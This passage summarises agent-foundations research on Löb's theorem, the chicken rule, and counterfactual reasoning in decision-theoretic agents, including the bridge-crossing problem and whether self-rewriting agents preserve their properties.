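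A comment on *Musings on Exploration* adds that Löb's theorem fails if "P is provable" is replaced by "P has probability at least 0.95", so results about the chicken rule may not carry over to agents that act on high probability. This also matters for Benson-Tilsen's question of whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their properties over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, but not for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues sketch results for several versions of UDT that maximize expected utility.

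*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objects that letting the agent's probabilities follow proofs less closely is an arbitrary fix, because following proofs more closely improves the probabilities in every other way, yet would make the agent fail again. The post suggests that the agent keep separate estimates of what each action would cause. These should match the conditional probabilities in practice, but a proof that crossing is bad would not force the agent to lower its estimate for crossing. If the agent estimates 10 for crossing and 0 for the stream, it crosses, and both estimates are correct. The Löb argument fails because a proof of the explosion would not have stopped the agent from crossing. The post offers this only as a proof of concept and does not give a general procedure for learning such estimates.
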